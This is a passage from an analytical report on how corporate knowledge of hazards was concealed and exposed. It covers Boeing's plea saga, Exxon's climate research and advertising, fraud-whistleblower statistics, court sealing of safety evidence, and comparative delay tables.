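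That agreement had two days left to run in January 2024 when a panel blew out of a MAX over Oregon. Prosecutors decided that May that Boeing had breached it by not setting up the anti-fraud programme it had promised. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the deal, partly because of how the two sides planned to choose an independent monitor. In 2025 prosecutors agreed instead to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor wrote that the new deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he believed he had no power to refuse it, and he dismissed the case that November. The families' appeals had failed by May 2026, so Boeing will not face a criminal trial over the charge unless the Supreme Court revives the case.

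## Exxon's climate research: archives, former employees and reporters

In 2015, two groups of reporters pieced together what Exxon had learned about global warming since the 1970s. They interviewed retired scientists and read company papers, many of them in archives open to researchers. Exxon was then under no pressure like that on Boeing, which handed over Forkner's messages because investigators were already looking into two crashes.

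### From a briefing to a research programme

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told its management committee that scientists generally agreed people were most likely to change the climate by burning fossil fuels. The committee included the chairman and the president. In 1978 he told a wider audience of Exxon staff that, according to outside researchers, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 3°C on average, and by as much as 10°C at the poles. He thought there were five to ten years left before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

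This account comes from InsideClimate News, a non-profit news organisation whose articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Black was reporting other people's results, but Exxon soon began its own research. Henry Shaw, who led it at first, argued in 1978 that the company needed scientists credible enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". He also expected governments to pass laws affecting the oil business and wanted Exxon to have a say in them.

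Nobody knew how quickly the oceans absorbed carbon dioxide. If they absorbed it quickly, oil companies would have more time to adapt. In August 1979 Exxon fitted instruments to a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to sample the air and the sea between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. It budgeted just over $1 million for three years of sampling, at a time when its research budget was about $300 million a year. Garvey, the project's main researcher, told Congress that the Columbia University scientists who took part had insisted on being free to publish (Garvey, 2019).

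Shaw and Garvey also planned to measure carbon isotopes in 100 bottles of vintage French wine. As with Patterson's lead, the isotopes would help show whether the carbon came from fuel or felled forests. Exxon cancelled the tanker project in 1982 after federal funding fell through, and its team published only a paper on methods. Taro Takahashi of Columbia later used the tanker measurements in studies published in 1990 and 2009.

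The company had meanwhile turned to computer models, which its mathematicians and physicists built with outside academics. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical laboratory at Exxon, reported that the models' results agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The team had also examined and rejected a study by a prominent scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicted less than 1°C of warming. Cohen warned that publishing the results might attract the press but said that Exxon had an ethical duty to allow publication. At least three papers appeared in 1983 and 1984.

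In 1979 a summer intern at Exxon, Steve Knisely, calculated that the industry might have to leave 80 per cent of its recoverable fuel in the ground to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide from doubling. The staff disagreed about how bad the warming would be. In 1981 one of them wrote that its early effects would be "well short of catastrophic". Cohen thought this too reassuring and replied that warming after 2030 might well be catastrophic for a substantial part of humanity.

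In November 1982 an Exxon environmental manager sent 15 executives and managers a 43-page primer on global warming, with instructions not to distribute it outside the company. It included a graph of expected warming and estimated that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by between 1.3 and 3.1°C. Preventing this warming, it said, "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". The primer also argued that large changes in energy use would be premature while the science was so uncertain.

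Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Exxon cut staff, including many who worked on climate. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, and governments began discussing limits on emissions. Exxon helped found the Global Climate Coalition, a business alliance that opposed such limits. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act was highly unlikely to make much difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. Cohen later published views close to Raymond's, so the history cannot be reduced to managers silencing honest scientists.

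### Retired scientists and open archives

InsideClimate News published its first article on 16 September 2015, after eight months of work. Its reporters had interviewed former Exxon employees and federal officials, read hundreds of pages of internal papers, and gone through thousands of documents in archives at the University of Texas, MIT and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Inside Climate News' *Exxon The Road Not Taken* (2015) made key documents available online so readers could check the quotations. The primer was among them, so at least one copy had survived outside Exxon's control.

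The Los Angeles Times (2015) followed in October, working with Columbia University's journalism school. Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew* credits recent graduates of the school with the investigation. They used Exxon's historical collection in Texas and the papers of its Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary.

The Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth’s melting Arctic* (2015) begins with a shareholder who asked Exxon in 1990 for a plan to cut emissions. The board answered that the facts and the likely effects were "very unclear". Yet engineers at Exxon and Imperial were already allowing for a warmer climate in their Arctic plans. This casts doubt on the board's answer but does not quite prove that the board was lying, because careful engineers also plan for dangers that may never arrive.

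The Calgary papers were open to researchers, but according to the Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com*, the newspaper's researchers first went to see them in 2015. Probably few people before them had a reason to consult the papers. By the late 1990s Exxon was a well-known opponent of climate policy, and a critic would have looked into its lobbying and donations, not searched a museum for evidence that it had once done good climate research. Michael Mann, a leading climate scientist and a frequent target of groups that dispute warming, had not heard of Exxon's programme until InsideClimate News told him.

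Evidence of Exxon's climate research had been in print since 1983, in journal articles that carried the names of its scientists. A climatologist who read one in 1984 would have found nothing scandalous in it, because the company was not yet campaigning against climate science. Once it was, few people had reason to look up old papers on ocean heat. Nor did anyone have a lawyer's incentive to read the archived boxes, as Bilott did when he organized DuPont's files for a client.

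*The Imperial Oil Files* (DeMelle, 2019) reports that DeSmog, a website that investigates climate denial, also spent several years collecting documents in Calgary. DeSmog and the Climate Investigations Center put more than 300 of them online.

### Private papers and newspaper advertisements

ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, accused the reporters of quoting selectively and invited people to read the documents for themselves. Two Harvard historians of science, Supran and Oreskes (2017), did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents, including the papers the company had offered in its defence and paid advertisements in the New York Times written like opinion pieces.

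One of the two researchers read every document and recorded whether it accepted or doubted that warming was real and caused by people, that it was serious, and that anything could be done about it. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36 documents, and in 89 per cent of cases they agreed on the document's overall position on whether warming was real and caused by people. The percentages exclude documents that took no position.

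| Type of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Accepted that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertisements | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertisements that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. One from 1997 said scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise.

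The 80 per cent figure for internal documents depends on an allowance for reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that the planet was warming in documents dated up to 1990, and doubts that people were the cause in documents dated up to 1995, the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, first reached those conclusions. Without the allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents accepted human-caused warming outright, 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt. The allowance seems fair, because a scientist in 1982 could reasonably expect carbon dioxide to warm the planet while doubting that anyone could yet measure the effect. But the 80 per cent figure alone overstates how much certainty the documents expressed.

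The dates also complicate any comparison between the internal documents and the advertisements. All but two of the documents are older than the panel's 1990 report, while the advertisements run from 1989 to 2004. Comparing the advertisements with peer-reviewed papers is safer, because ExxonMobil's scientists published papers that contradicted the advertisements in the same years.

### How good were the forecasts?

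In 2023 the same two historians, Supran and Oreskes, and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which examined the company's numerical forecasts rather than its statements. They found 16 temperature forecasts in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academics, and had taken the other four from outsiders.

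Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the warming that followed, usually up to 2019. They counted a forecast as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed trends was within the uncertainty in the figures. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 forecasts (63 per cent) were accurate. Some documents contained several versions of one forecast, for high and low emissions, and counting each set only once gives 10 out of 12 (83 per cent), the upper end of the published range. In a second test, which corrected for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide, 75 per cent were accurate by either way of counting.

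They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of somebody who had predicted no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no change)

A forecast that was wrong by 0.1°C, when predicting no change would have been wrong by 0.5°C, has a skill of 80 per cent. Exxon's models averaged 72 per cent, and Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

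The forecast in the 1982 primer had a skill score of 82 per cent but narrowly failed the test of accuracy. Forecasts with wide margins of error pass that test more easily, and some of the forecasts that failed had no margin at all. The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming.

The 16 forecasts averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists' public forecasts. The study is therefore strong evidence that ExxonMobil had good grounds to trust climate models when Raymond and his successor, Rex Tillerson, were disparaging them. It is also evidence that the company had no private forecast better than those available to the public.

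### ExxonMobil's reply

Exxon said that it had never suppressed its research, and listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists since 1983. Its spokesman Richard Keil said that they had always been "solidly within the mainstream" of scientific opinion. This is a substantial defence when Exxon is compared with DuPont, which told nobody outside the company about its tests on pregnant workers.

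Governments also knew about the danger. President Johnson's science advisers wrote in 1965 that burning fossil fuels might produce marked changes in climate by 2000. In 1971 President Nixon's advisers proposed a network of stations to monitor carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government records. In 1977 the National Academy of Sciences called for "a lively sense of urgency". The US Energy Department praised Exxon's work in 1979 and again under President Reagan.

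The charge of selective quotation has some force too. An internal study of 1979 is often quoted as saying that fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The sentence appears in a list headed as the most widely held theory, and the memo goes on to say that the models were very uncertain. Supran and colleagues quote the phrase in their 2023 summary as something Exxon had known. The 1982 primer, which warned of catastrophe, also stated that there was no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming yet. (Keil was less convincing about the tanker. He said the project had nothing to do with carbon dioxide emissions, but Shaw wrote in 1979 that it would provide information on the growth of carbon dioxide in the air.)

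Supran and Oreskes accept much of this. They conclude that Exxon did not suppress climate science but contributed to it, and that its papers reflected what scientists knew at the time. They object to what it told the public. Other authors had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, which suggests at most a few hundred readers, whereas the advertisements reached millions. One advertisement from 2000 used temperatures from the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming was natural, and the scientist who had collected the data called this "very misleading".

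In 2020, Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, published a formal criticism of Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study of the company's climate communications. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, report his two main points, that they had looked at less than 3 per cent of the advertisements and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. They replied that most of the advertisements had nothing to do with climate. They also pointed out that Swarup cited a hostile review that ExxonMobil had paid for as part of its defence in lawsuits. Their 2017 study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they disclosed.

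To answer the first point, Supran and Oreskes searched again and found 1,448 advertisements, most of them irrelevant. In the resulting addendum, they lowered their figure for the share expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 from 81 to 72 per cent. Over all years the share was 51 per cent, because later advertisements dealt more with cutting emissions.

The second point is stronger. Before the merger, Mobil ran the newspaper campaign, while nearly all the internal documents came from Exxon, so Mobil's advertisements can't show that Exxon contradicted its own research. Supran and Oreskes answer that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both firms, but this addresses blame rather than what each firm knew. Their evidence on Mobil is more useful. In a 1983 report, Mobil described the possible warming and warned that concern about it might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Exxon's own communications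 plan from 1988–89 was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and Raymond gave his Beijing speech two years before the merger.

### An open danger and a late proof

Of the four situations that people call a cover-up, Exxon's comes closest to an open debate that an industry tries to steer. Exxon's scientists had warned its managers, so the knowledge was not lost between departments, and the company published its main modelling results. The case differs from leaded gasoline because Exxon's research was sound and outsiders were free to contradict it. The company used its money and reputation to make the public less sure of what its scientists were reporting. With shareholders, it came closer to simply withholding information. InsideClimate News found that Exxon's annual reports to securities regulators did not discuss the carbon problem at the height of its research, when worries about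 carbon dioxide were already affecting its plans for a huge gas field off Indonesia.

If Exxon's knowledge dates from Black's briefing in 1977, the 1965 report warned the public 12 years earlier, and the National Academy's report did so the same year. A stricter historian might not count a public warning until the United Nations panel in 1990, which makes the delay 13 years. But Black was summarising outside research, so if the evidence was too weak to warn the public in 1977, it would also have been too weak to count as knowledge inside Exxon.

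For top management, the proof delay is 38 years, from 1977 to 2015. By 1984, anyone could have shown from the journals that Exxon's scientists understood the problem. The reporters mainly added evidence that the scientists had told their superiors. Earlier proof would have revealed no new danger, but it might have made Raymond's doubts harder to believe in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions.

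### The papers go to court

Lawsuits brought the asbestos and tobacco papers to light, whereas Exxon's papers were largely published first and then gave lawyers material for new cases. By January 2023, Supran and colleagues had counted dozens of suits by American cities, counties and states against ExxonMobil and other companies. Massachusetts accuses ExxonMobil of running deceptive campaigns that contradicted what it had long known. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of these cases, which is a reason to check their textual counts, though they have published the passages they counted. The Philippine human rights commission found in 2022 that large fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science.

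New York lost the first of these cases to reach trial. Its attorney general had begun investigating in 2015 but eventually sued on a narrow question of securities law. The state alleged that ExxonMobil told investors it was assuming one future cost of carbon regulation but used lower figures in its own planning. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company because the state had not proved that any statement would have misled a reasonable investor. He stressed that this was a securities case, not a climate case, so his ruling has little bearing on Black's briefing or the newspaper advertisements.

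Much of the argument in the other cases has been about which courts should hear them and which laws apply. The oil companies wanted the cases in federal court, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to take up that question, and in January 2025 it declined to stop a suit by Honolulu. That May, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the city and county of Boulder to proceed against ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company. In August 2025 the two companies asked the US Supreme Court to hold that federal law rules out such claims. If they are right, a court could dismiss such a case without deciding whether Exxon misled anyone.

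## Counts across many cases: which routes bring evidence out and what keeps it sealed

Lawsuits brought out much of the decisive evidence in the asbestos, tobacco, PFOA and GM cases. That may partly reflect how historians choose their subjects, since they prefer cases with plenty of documents and lawsuits produce millions of them. Researchers who have counted large numbers of cases disagree about how much lawsuits matter.

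### Who exposes a fraud first

The most careful count concerns financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each large fraud at an American company between 1996 and 2004. (Zingales later co-wrote the study of DuPont's decision to keep polluting.)

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, on the reasoning that lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. The study kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that a judge had dismissed or that the company had settled for less than $3 million. After a last check for weak claims, 216 alleged frauds remained. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of the 216 may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

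For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news reports to find who had started the chain of events. In the case of the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. The press usually calls Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the scandal was already under way when she came forward. Share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent around the dates the researchers chose, which suggests that they usually picked the right moment.

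In 64 cases the company exposed itself, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Often lost their jobs, occasionally won large rewards |
| Short sellers, who bet on a share price falling | 14.5% | Profited directly |
| Financial analysts | about 14% | Promotion no likelier, demotion less likely |
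| Journalists | 13% | Somewhat better careers |
| Regulators of a particular industry | 13% | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Often lost the client |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | 7% | Not studied |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees |

Auditors and the SEC, which have a legal duty to look for false accounts, together found fewer than one fraud in five. Journalists did better with the largest frauds. Weighting each case by the fines and settlements that followed raises their share to 24 per cent.

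Employees learn of fraud through their work, but reporting it puts their jobs at risk. Of those who reported fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. A lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare cases, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Weak suits were less common in healthcare, so the rewards don't appear to have attracted more baseless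 accusations. The comparison relies on only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the percentages could easily have come out differently.

The evidence on other careers is thinner. Three of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud (18 per cent) won promotion within a year, compared with 10 per cent of comparable colleagues. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the account that year, compared with about 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

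### From false accounts to dangerous products

A product danger could enter this sample only if it cost shareholders money, so the asbestos industry of 1935 would not have appeared in it. Short sellers, analysts and auditors, who study company accounts for a living, made 39 per cent of the discoveries, but no comparable profession makes a living by checking manufacturers' studies on rats.

Law firms probably matter more for product dangers than their 3 per cent share suggests. Since 1995, shareholders have had to present evidence of fraud before they can use discovery, but Robert Bilott could demand DuPont's files before he knew what had killed the cattle.

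The findings about employees apply better to industrial dangers. An engineer who sees a bad test result has the same advantage over outsiders as a bookkeeper who sees a false invoice, and risks the same retaliation. In one of the fraud cases, an employee of the power company Northeast Utilities encountered misconduct by managers while trying to maintain safety standards. But the large rewards went to people who exposed fraud against the government, and someone who finds a chemical in a town's tap water usually couldn't claim one.

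### Where researchers find company papers

Public health researchers get internal company documents almost entirely from lawsuits. In *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014) searched two medical databases for studies based on documents that companies had not meant to publish. They found 361 as of April 2011, and in 350 of them (97 per cent) the documents came from litigation. Tobacco company documents were the most common source, used in 325 studies (90 per cent), followed by drug company documents, used in 20.

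The archive from the tobacco settlements accounts for most of that 97 per cent. Of the 36 studies not about tobacco, about three quarters used litigation papers, and eight used documents that the company itself had supplied.

Only one of the review's 361 studies is counted as using a whistleblower's documents, and courts later released those documents too. Yet five articles in *JAMA* in 1995 drew heavily on the box of documents that "Mr Butts" sent to Stanton Glantz. The review must have left out most of these articles or counted the leaked documents as products of litigation, so it probably understates what leaks contributed.

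Most of these studies examined how companies behaved, and 326 dealt with strategy, such as marketing. Only 33 used the papers to study the health effects of a product or exposure. This research has therefore done much more to prove what companies knew than to inform the public of new dangers.

The chemical industry has attracted far less of this work. Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, searched 28 databases and found 18 papers that met their criteria. Half concerned Monsanto, mainly its weedkiller glyphosate, and most of the rest dealt with asbestos or PFOA and related chemicals. Fifteen used documents that first became public through litigation, and seven used leaked memos, so at least four used both. Leaks look much more important here than in the tobacco research, although 18 papers are too few to give a reliable share. Dong and Gagnon also excluded papers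 that found no hidden influence by a company, so their sample cannot show how often a company's files contain no evidence of it.

One of the 18 papers describes a barrier outside the courts. A chemical company can mark data it gives EPA as confidential business information. Making this claim costs the company nothing and officials seldom check it, but an official who wrongly discloses the data can go to prison.

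### Half of the largest cases

Documents produced in discovery became harder for the public to see after 1984, when the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the Seattle Times from publishing a small religious group's membership and donor records. The newspaper had obtained them in discovery after the group sued it. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that pretrial testimony was not a public part of a trial. According to Reuters, defence lawyers used the ruling to make protective orders routine in lawsuits over dangerous products. Ronald Motley was under no such order when he spread the Sumner Simpson papers in 1978.

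For decades nobody knew how much health and safety evidence courts were sealing. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (2019), given to Congress, describes how the two and two other Reuters reporters tried to find out. They used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016, and found sealed material in at least 65 per cent of the product liability cases. Some of that material was surely harmless to seal, such as claimants' medical records, so the reporters also read through the court records of the 115 largest *multidistrict litigations* over products in the previous 20 years. In these, one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits. The 115 covered nearly 250,000 claims.

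In 55 of the 115 cases, or 48 per cent, judges allowed evidence about public health or safety to be filed under seal. In 85 per cent of those 55, the judge gave no reason, although nearly every federal appeals court requires one.

The reporters could not read the sealed papers, so they worked out the subject of each from unredacted passages and other filings. They will have missed cases in which nothing public described the sealed papers. They may also have counted some papers that would have told doctors little new.

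The longest account in the series is about OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) describes how West Virginia sued the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, in 2001 for misleading doctors about the risks. Purdue's sales pitch was that one dose gave steady relief for 12 hours. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury that this pitch was dangerously false, but he kept the evidence sealed. Purdue then settled for $10 million. At least 16 other judges sealed Purdue's papers without explanation, and in 2010 a judge in Mississippi refused to let a lawyer show 21 of them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

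The evidence became public in 2016, when the Los Angeles Times obtained leaked copies of the papers. They showed that the drug often wore off early, which could leave patients in withdrawal. When doctors complained, Purdue's sales staff advised larger doses.

Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths in those 12 years. Nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if Stephens had unsealed the file. By 2016 the epidemic had spread to heroin, and the public had known for years that OxyContin was addictive. In 2007 Purdue paid $600 million over criminal charges about its marketing. The sealed papers concerned how long a dose lasted, a narrower question that still affected how much doctors prescribed. Purdue says it always gave the FDA all the information the agency required.

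### Why the injured side agrees

Secrecy begins when a claimant asks for documents. The company usually refuses to hand them over without a protective order, and the claimant's lawyer accepts one because fighting it would delay the case. In 45 of the 55 cases, the order let the parties mark almost any document confidential. When the lawyer later needs those documents for an argument in court, a stricter test applies and the judge should weigh the public interest, but the lawyer often files them under seal and cites the company's "confidential" stamp as the reason. Reuters (2019) found that plaintiffs' lawyers had filed the sealed evidence in nearly all of the 55 cases.

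At settlement, the company has a reason to pay for silence. If a claim is worth $2 million and publishing the evidence would bring ten more like it, the company could pay the first claimant $5 million to keep quiet and still save $17 million. The claimant may need the money for medical bills, and bar rules require the claimant's lawyer to put the client first. Future customers would gain from publication, but they have no lawyer in the case.

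Judges with crowded schedules rarely object. Stephens told Reuters, "This case was sealed because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it."

Lawyers contested secrecy in 23 of the 55 cases, but judges nearly always refused to unseal the evidence. In a rare success in Los Angeles in 2004, the lawyer Garo Mardirossian persuaded a judge to release General Motors tests showing that stronger car roofs reduced injuries in rollovers. Lawyers across the country had known about the tests for years but could not discuss them freely. Getting them released cost about $100,000 in staff time. Mardirossian's researcher, Paula Lawlor, took more than 1,000 pages to the road safety regulator, which doubled the required roof strength in 2009. The agency was already reviewing the rule and has not said how much her documents mattered.

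### The case for protective orders, and attempts to limit them

Some secrecy is reasonable. A rival should not get a company's recipe by suing it, and an injured person should not have to make her medical history public. The donors to the religious group in the 1984 case had done nothing to lose their privacy. Companies also point out that an accusation in a lawsuit may be false, and that regulators can demand information themselves.

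The strongest practical argument for secrecy is speed. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide for judges, observes that parties hand over documents more readily when doing so does not make them public. Without protective orders, companies might contest every request, and claimants might see fewer documents. This argument supports secrecy while lawyers exchange documents, but it is a much weaker reason to seal the few they later use in court.

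*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) found that judges granted nearly all protective orders that both sides had agreed on, and that most federal judges rejected none in the period studied. The study tested another argument from defenders of the system, that judges grant protective orders only for good cause. *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) examined 100 proposed orders of this kind from January 2018 and found that many relied on stock wording and confused the low standard for exchanging documents privately with the high standard for sealing a court file.

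Reformers have mostly tried to restrict secrecy where public safety is at stake. A bill to do this failed in the US Senate by two votes in 1994, and its successors, known as the Sunshine in Litigation Act, had failed in every Congress up to 2019. Business groups said the legislation would make lawsuits slower and more expensive. Texas and Florida have rules that limit the sealing of health and safety evidence. In 2016 the road safety regulator suggested that judges write an exception into protective orders so that lawyers could send the agency evidence of defects. The consumer product regulator later did the same, but the FDA had not done so by 2019.

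Lawyers can also ask for narrower confidentiality orders without waiting for Congress. In one lawsuit over talcum powder, the lawyer Eric Holland negotiated an order that let Johnson & Johnson keep little more than trade secrets and personal information confidential. Company papers showing that its talc had sometimes tested positive for asbestos then became public, and scientists presented them to the FDA.

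In 2026, limits on sealing in federal courts still depended largely on individual judges. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reported that only 11 federal trial districts, or 12 per cent, had a local rule stating their appeals court's standard for sealing civil records. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]* describe that standard as strict, requiring a party to show a compelling need for secrecy. But their data on more than two million federal cases cast doubt on whether judges apply it strictly, according to ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026).

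### One scandal, two answers

No group exposed more than 17 per cent of the frauds, while lawsuits supplied the documents for 97 per cent of the public health studies. These figures are compatible because they describe different stages of a scandal. An employee may tip off a newspaper, whose story prompts lawsuits that force the company to hand over its files. Dyck and colleagues would credit the employee or the newspaper, while Wieland and colleagues would record litigation as the source. Tobacco followed roughly this course, from Merrell Williams's leak to the state lawsuits and the document archive they produced.

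The counts all show that inside information matters, whether an employee already has it or a court compels the company to produce it. They also give little reason to rely on official monitors alone, since auditors and the SEC exposed few of the frauds and judges seldom questioned secrecy that both sides wanted.

Scholars can study only the company documents that courts or leakers have released. If the evidence in about half of the largest product cases is partly sealed, as Reuters' figures indicate, readers can infer little about what an industry's files contain from a shortage of studies on it.

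## Did the danger become public before or after people were harmed?

In most of the seven cases, people were already ill, injured or dead when outsiders first had good public evidence of the danger. In the table below, "first visible victims" means the earliest people whose injuries someone outside the company traced to the product. Where a row covers two hazards, a semicolon separates their dates.

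| Case | Knowledge date | First visible victims | Danger date | Proof date | Warning delay | Proof delay | What broke the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (factory workers; insulation workers) | 1933; 1952 | 1899 | 1930; 1964 | 1978 | −3; 12 years | 45; 26 years | Injury lawsuit |
| Tobacco (lung cancer; addiction) | 1953; 1963 | 1950 | 1950 or 1964; 1988 | 1994 | −3 or 11; 25 years | 41; 31 years | Leak, then a state lawsuit |
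| PFOA | 1970 | Cattle by 1998, residents about 2011 | Late 1980s to 2011 | 2001–2003 | Just under 20 to about 40 years | 31–33 years | Farmer's lawsuit |
| GM ignition switch | 2002, 2007 or 2012 | 2006 | 2014 | 2014 | 12, 7 or under 2 years | 12, 7 or under 2 years | Comparison of two parts |
| Leaded gasoline | 1923 (warnings only) | Factory workers 1924, children 1979 | 1965–1979 | None | 42–56 years | None | Independent measurement |
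| Boeing 737 MAX | 2012 or 2016 | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 6 years or 29 months | 7 years or 40 months | Crash investigation |
| Exxon | 1977 | None identifiable | 1965, 1977 or 1990 | 2015 | −12, 0 or 13 years | 38 years | Archives and former employees |

The figures for leaded gasoline are the least certain because they are based on the assumption that GM knew of the danger once it received warning letters, before sales began. An average delay would mean little because it would leave out concealments that nobody has discovered.

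### Victims, latency and investigators

Outsiders learned of the dangers of asbestos, tobacco, the GM switch and the 737 MAX through harm to people, and of PFOA through dead cattle. Leaded gasoline killed refinery workers in 1924, but the evidence that it endangered everyone else came from lead measured in snow, seawater and children's teeth. Scientists warned about carbon dioxide before anyone could identify a person it had harmed. Exxon published its main modelling results in 1983 and 1984, making it the only one of the seven companies whose own findings became public before harm was visible.

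The warning delay depends on more than latency. Asbestosis takes years to develop, yet doctors had described it before Raybestos received its first known claim. A loose ignition switch can cause harm instantly, yet GM's stayed dangerous for years without a public warning. If a company and outsiders both have to wait for people to fall ill, latency delays them both. The company learns of the danger earlier when it has a faster method, usually an animal experiment. Rats and mice live for only two or three years, so a laboratory can find a cancer in them long before a doctor could see it in workers. Johns-Manville heard about Leroy Gardner's mouse experiment twelve years before Richard Doll published his study of asbestos workers.

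Latency also makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Lung cancer from asbestos appears about 20 to 25 years after the first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. Doll found the extra cancers among people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. By then the factory had better dust control, but few people had worked under the new conditions long enough to show whether those conditions were safe. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, call this gap the "latency lacuna". They suspect it skewed another study of the same factory, which suggested in 1964 that the danger to life might have gone completely.

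The number of victims is also a poor guide to how long a danger stays hidden. Smoking killed far more people than anything else in the table, but the public learned that it causes lung cancer at roughly the same time as the manufacturers. The flaw in the MAX became public within about a week of the first crash, while the deaths in GM's cars happened a few at a time, in crashes that looked like ordinary accidents. Deaths and injuries seem to draw attention to a product when many happen together or when the injury is unusual.

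An airliner crash also brings in investigators whose job is to explain it. In GM's case, the road safety agency's own contractors worked out the cause in 2007, but the agency was free not to open a formal investigation. A duty to find the cause probably matters more than the existence of an agency, although seven cases that differ in so many ways are not enough to establish this.

### Vinyl chloride

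Four other cases help test these patterns. Vinyl chloride caused cancer, which takes years to develop, but the warning came after only a short delay. The other three dangers came to light without an injured person starting the inquiry.

| Case | Knowledge date | Public date | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (liver cancer) | November 1972 | January 1974 | 14 months | Workers' deaths |
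| Volkswagen diesel cars | 2006 | May 2014 or September 2015 | 8 or 9 years | Road tests by outside researchers |
| Theranos blood tests | 2013 | October 2015 | About 2 years | Employees and a reporter |
| Citicorp Center | July 1978 | May 1995 | Nearly 17 years | A writer who overheard the story |

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. From 1954 the accepted limit in American factories was 500 parts per million of air. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes a 1959 letter in which a Dow Chemical toxicologist told his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that long exposure at this level would cause "rather appreciable injury". He asked his counterpart to keep the opinion confidential. Dow published its animal results two years later, but the limit did not change. When an advisory body proposed a limit of 50 parts per million, manufacturers objected, and the body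 put off the change.

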